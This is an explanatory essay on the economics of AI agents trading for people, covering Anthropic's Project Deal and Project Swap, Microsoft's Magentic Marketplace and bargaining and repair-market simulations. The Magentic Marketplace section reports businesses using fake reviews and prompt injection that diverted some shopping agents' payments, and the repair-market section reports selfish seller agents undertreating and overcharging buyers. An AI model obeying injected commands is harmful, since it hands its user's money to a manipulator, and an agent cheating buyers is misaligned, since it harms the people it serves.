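A cartel that raises its price drives some buyers away, which lowers total welfare. But when two agents haggle over a single used bicycle, the price only decides how buyer and seller divide the gain, as long as the deal goes ahead. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market in which AI agents haggled over people's real belongings. People whose agents ran on a stronger model got better prices, and those with a weaker one didn't seem to notice.

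### A market among colleagues

In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each employee's answers became the instructions for an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

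Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one version, an all-Opus one, counted. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

### What a better price is worth

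In the mixed markets, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, and an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. If the bike were worth $20 to the seller and $80 to the buyer, the higher price would raise the seller's gain from $18 to $45 and cut the buyer's from $42 to $15, leaving their combined gain at $60.

The table sorts Anthropic's main estimates by whether they could have changed the total.

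| What changed with Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | Effect on total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the same item when Opus sold it | $2.68 higher | None: money moves from buyer to seller |
| Price of the same item when Opus bought it | $2.45 lower | None: money moves from seller to buyer |
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | Could raise it |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher (p = 0.057) | Could raise it |

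The price differences are large for a market where the median item cost $12. Anthropic acknowledges that they may be somewhat overstated, because Opus agents could have been better at finding good opportunities as well as at haggling.

Two more deals per person may not be a gain for everyone. The number of items was limited, so an Opus agent that bought a lamp may have just reached it before a Haiku agent did. Comparing people in the same market can't distinguish extra trade from trade taken from someone else. The totals don't clearly show extra trade either. The agents made 782 deals across the four markets. The real market had 186 of them, slightly fewer than the average of 199 in the other three.

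If a stronger model only gets its user a better price, paying for it is a social dilemma. Suppose it costs $1 more per deal. A seller who upgrades alone gets $2.68 more, and the buyer can then win back $2.45 by upgrading too. The price ends up 23 cents higher than it started, and each side has spent $1. Both are worse off, yet neither would gain by switching back alone. The upgrade is worthwhile for the pair only if the stronger agents find or complete deals that the weaker ones would have missed.

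### What people noticed

In a survey, Anthropic showed the employees the results of all four markets and asked them to rank what they had bought and sold in each. Twenty-eight people had been represented by Haiku in one mixed market and by Opus in the other. Of these, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result, a split that could easily be due to chance. They also rated individual deals on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06.

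Anthropic worries that people with weaker agents may be worse off without realising it. They would then see no reason to switch, so competition between the companies that supply agents might not close the gap. People may also have cared much more about what they got than about two or three dollars, and 28 people are too few to rule out a modest preference for Opus.

Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. Items from aggressive sellers fetched about $6 more, but those sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1. If anything, aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others.

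However, the participants in this market were volunteers who worked together, and one told Claude that he didn't want to seem like a haggler and hoped to "facilitate trade". No companies took part, and nobody was trying to trick the agents. Hard bargaining might matter more among strangers with more at stake.

### Agents that don't know what people want

One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Two agents can agree on a reasonable price and still create no value, because a trade helps only if the buyer's agent is right about what the item is worth to the buyer. Hayek wrote about knowledge scattered among many people, and here the agent lacked knowledge that the person it represented had.

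Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested this more directly. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and had an agent trade for them. They also ranked ten books. The agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concludes that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. Longer interviews might therefore increase total welfare more than better negotiators would.

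### Good matches that agents miss

In a larger market, an agent also has to find the right seller. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which some agents shopped for customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. In the larger version, there were 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating, and a purchase that lacked any of these was worth nothing. A customer's gain from a purchase was:

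gain = value if everything fits (otherwise 0) − price paid

Bansal and colleagues set the value of a good match at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, a customer who wants outdoor seating ends up $22 better off at a restaurant that fits the request and charges $18, and $18 worse off at one that charges the same but has no outdoor seating. A bad match therefore costs the customer $40, far more than any likely difference in price.

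The measure of success is the sum of the customers' gains, which isn't total welfare because it leaves out the businesses. If every restaurant cut its prices by $1, the measure would rise even though money had only moved from the restaurants to the customers. A missed match is a loss on both measures, because the customer gets nothing useful and the restaurant still has to cook the meal.

In the theoretical optimum, every customer buys from the cheapest business that meets all their requirements. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to this optimum when a program gave each shopping agent the three best matches. The agents did less well when they had to write their own search queries and work through pages of results. The leading models still beat a simple rule that chooses the cheapest business with the right menu and ignores the customer's other requirements.

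When the agents received a list of 100 businesses instead of 3, customers' gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason as little as possible) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on the list. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is that agents favor early offers. Depending on the model, agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. When given a long list of businesses, they start more conversations with unsuitable ones, so the first offer is more likely to be poor. Taking the first offer does no harm when all the offers are equally good. But if shopping agents take it regardless of quality, a business will gain more from answering quickly than from lowering its prices or improving its food.

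Some businesses in the simulation also tried to manipulate the agents. They claimed false awards, invented customer reviews, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or used prompt injection (hiding commands to the model in ordinary text). These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked on GPT-4o and two small open models, and prompt injection often diverted all of those models' payments to the manipulator. As with the fake car sellers in Karten and colleagues' market, manipulation can leave customers with the wrong business as well as move money between businesses.

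All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact losses may be out of date. The agents also couldn't learn from one purchase to the next. The losses have a different cause from the price gaps in Project Deal. In these purchases, agents on both sides could have gained from a better match, and nobody received what the customers lost.

### When selfish offers raise the total

In one bargaining experiment, the most self-interested agents produced the most value for their group. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three traded coloured chips. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone. Chips of the other colours were worth between $0.10 and $1.00, and each player knew only their own values. Players took turns proposing nine trades in all, and the other two could accept or refuse each one.

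Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people and then repeated their games with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a "Bayesian" program written for this game. The program tracked how likely each possible set of values was, and ruled some out whenever a player accepted or refused a trade. It then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. The table shows how much of the possible gain each kind of group achieved, across versions with two to four colours.

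| Group | Share of the highest possible gain | Typical offers |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian programs | 74–80% | Ask for more chips than they give; often refused |
| People and GPT-4o | 54–69% | People: about equal numbers of chips. GPT-4o: generous and usually accepted |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% | Generous |

The programs' high score can't have come from exploiting weaker players, because all three members of a group were of the same kind. Each completed trade benefited both sides, so it raised the group's total, as in the trades that Endriss and colleagues studied. A refused offer used up a turn but did no other harm.

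An agent that wants to help its group can harm it by conceding too much when it doesn't know what the goods are worth to the other side. Suppose you trade three red chips, worth $0.60 each to you and $0.30 each to the other player, for one blue chip worth $0.90 to you and $0.20 to them. They gain $0.70 and accept, but you lose $0.90, so the group is $0.20 worse off. The language models often proposed trades that would have lost them money. GPT-4o's agents also gave up chips early that they could have used in better trades later.

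The programs may have won mainly because they were designed around the rules of this one game and so calculated well. An equally careful program that aimed to maximise the group's gain might have done better. Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so the experiment doesn't show how much a Bayesian program would take from a generous language model. Both language models date from 2024.

### Sellers that know more than buyers

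*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates a market like car repair, where the seller knows what is wrong but the buyer often can't tell, even afterwards, whether the repair was necessary. GPT-5.1 agents act as four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer's problem is equally likely to be small or big, and only the seller knows which. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and fixes both kinds. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

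Some ways of cheating destroy value and others only move money, as these figures show.

| What the seller does | Value created | Loss compared with honest treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Treats a small problem cheaply | 10 − 2 = 8 | None |
| Gives a big problem the expensive treatment | 10 − 6 = 4 | None |
| Gives a big problem the cheap treatment | 0 − 2 = −2 | 6 |
| Gives a small problem the expensive treatment | 10 − 6 = 4 | 4 |
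| Treats a small problem cheaply but charges for the expensive treatment | 10 − 2 = 8 | None |

When buyers and sellers met only once and no rules applied, sellers told to maximise their own payoff always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the high price, and so did sellers with no stated goal. Buyers avoided both kinds of seller. When a liability rule forced sellers to fix every problem, all the buyers took part. Selfish sellers still overcharged them, but this moved money from buyers to sellers without changing the total.

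Erlei and Meub then let the same agents meet for 16 rounds without liability. They varied whether buyers could see which treatment they had received and whether they could recognise individual sellers. The table averages their results over these four combinations. An efficiency of 0% means the group did no better than if every buyer had stayed out, and 100% is the best possible result.

| What sellers were told to care about | Efficiency | Seller's profit per round | Buyer's gain per round |
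|---|---|---|---|
| Their own payoff | 31% | 1.07 | 1.90 |
| Nothing in particular | 46% | 1.44 | 2.18 |
| Fairness between themselves and the buyer | 83% | 0.73 | 4.53 |
| The combined payoff of both | 88% | −0.30 | 5.79 |

Selfish sellers kept cheating, and buyers kept returning to them because they looked mainly at the price. Letting buyers recognise sellers didn't reliably help. In the market where buyers couldn't see the treatment, it raised the total when sellers had no stated goal and lowered it when they were selfish.

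Sellers told to maximise the combined payoff were honest but lost money. The price doesn't affect the combined payoff, so an agent with no other goal has no reason to cover its costs. A real business that priced like this would close, and its customers would lose an honest seller. These agents could have served their own goal better with a self-interested subgoal of breaking even. When buyers could see which treatment they received, the sellers made a small profit, and efficiency was still 84% to 95%.

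### When goods go to the best bargainer

Bargaining can send a resource to the best negotiator, even though a market is supposed to send it to whoever can use it best. Suppose an hour of compute is worth 1 task to its owner, 6 tasks to agent A and 4 to agent B. B, which runs on a stronger model, buys the hour for the equivalent of 2 tasks before A has made an offer. B and the owner both gain, but the hour produces 4 tasks instead of 6. In *Magentic Marketplace*, businesses gained the same kind of advantage by replying quickly.

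Resale can fix this. B should be willing to sell the hour to A at any price between 4 and 6, and the group then gets its 6 tasks. But if B is the better negotiator, the price will probably be close to 6, and A will gain almost nothing. If this keeps happening, B builds up credits and A runs short. A may then lose later auctions for resources it would use better, as can happen to a poor food bank. Tomašev and colleagues warn that markets of AI agents could increase inequality, and they discuss auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly.

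A second-price auction would give A the hour at a price of 4 if both agents bid honestly, and B wouldn't benefit from its skill at haggling. An organiser that wants to keep one-to-one bargaining could instead give every agent the same model. In Project Deal, the advantages of an Opus seller and an Opus buyer almost cancelled out. Agents that share a goal and trust each other's reports don't need to haggle.
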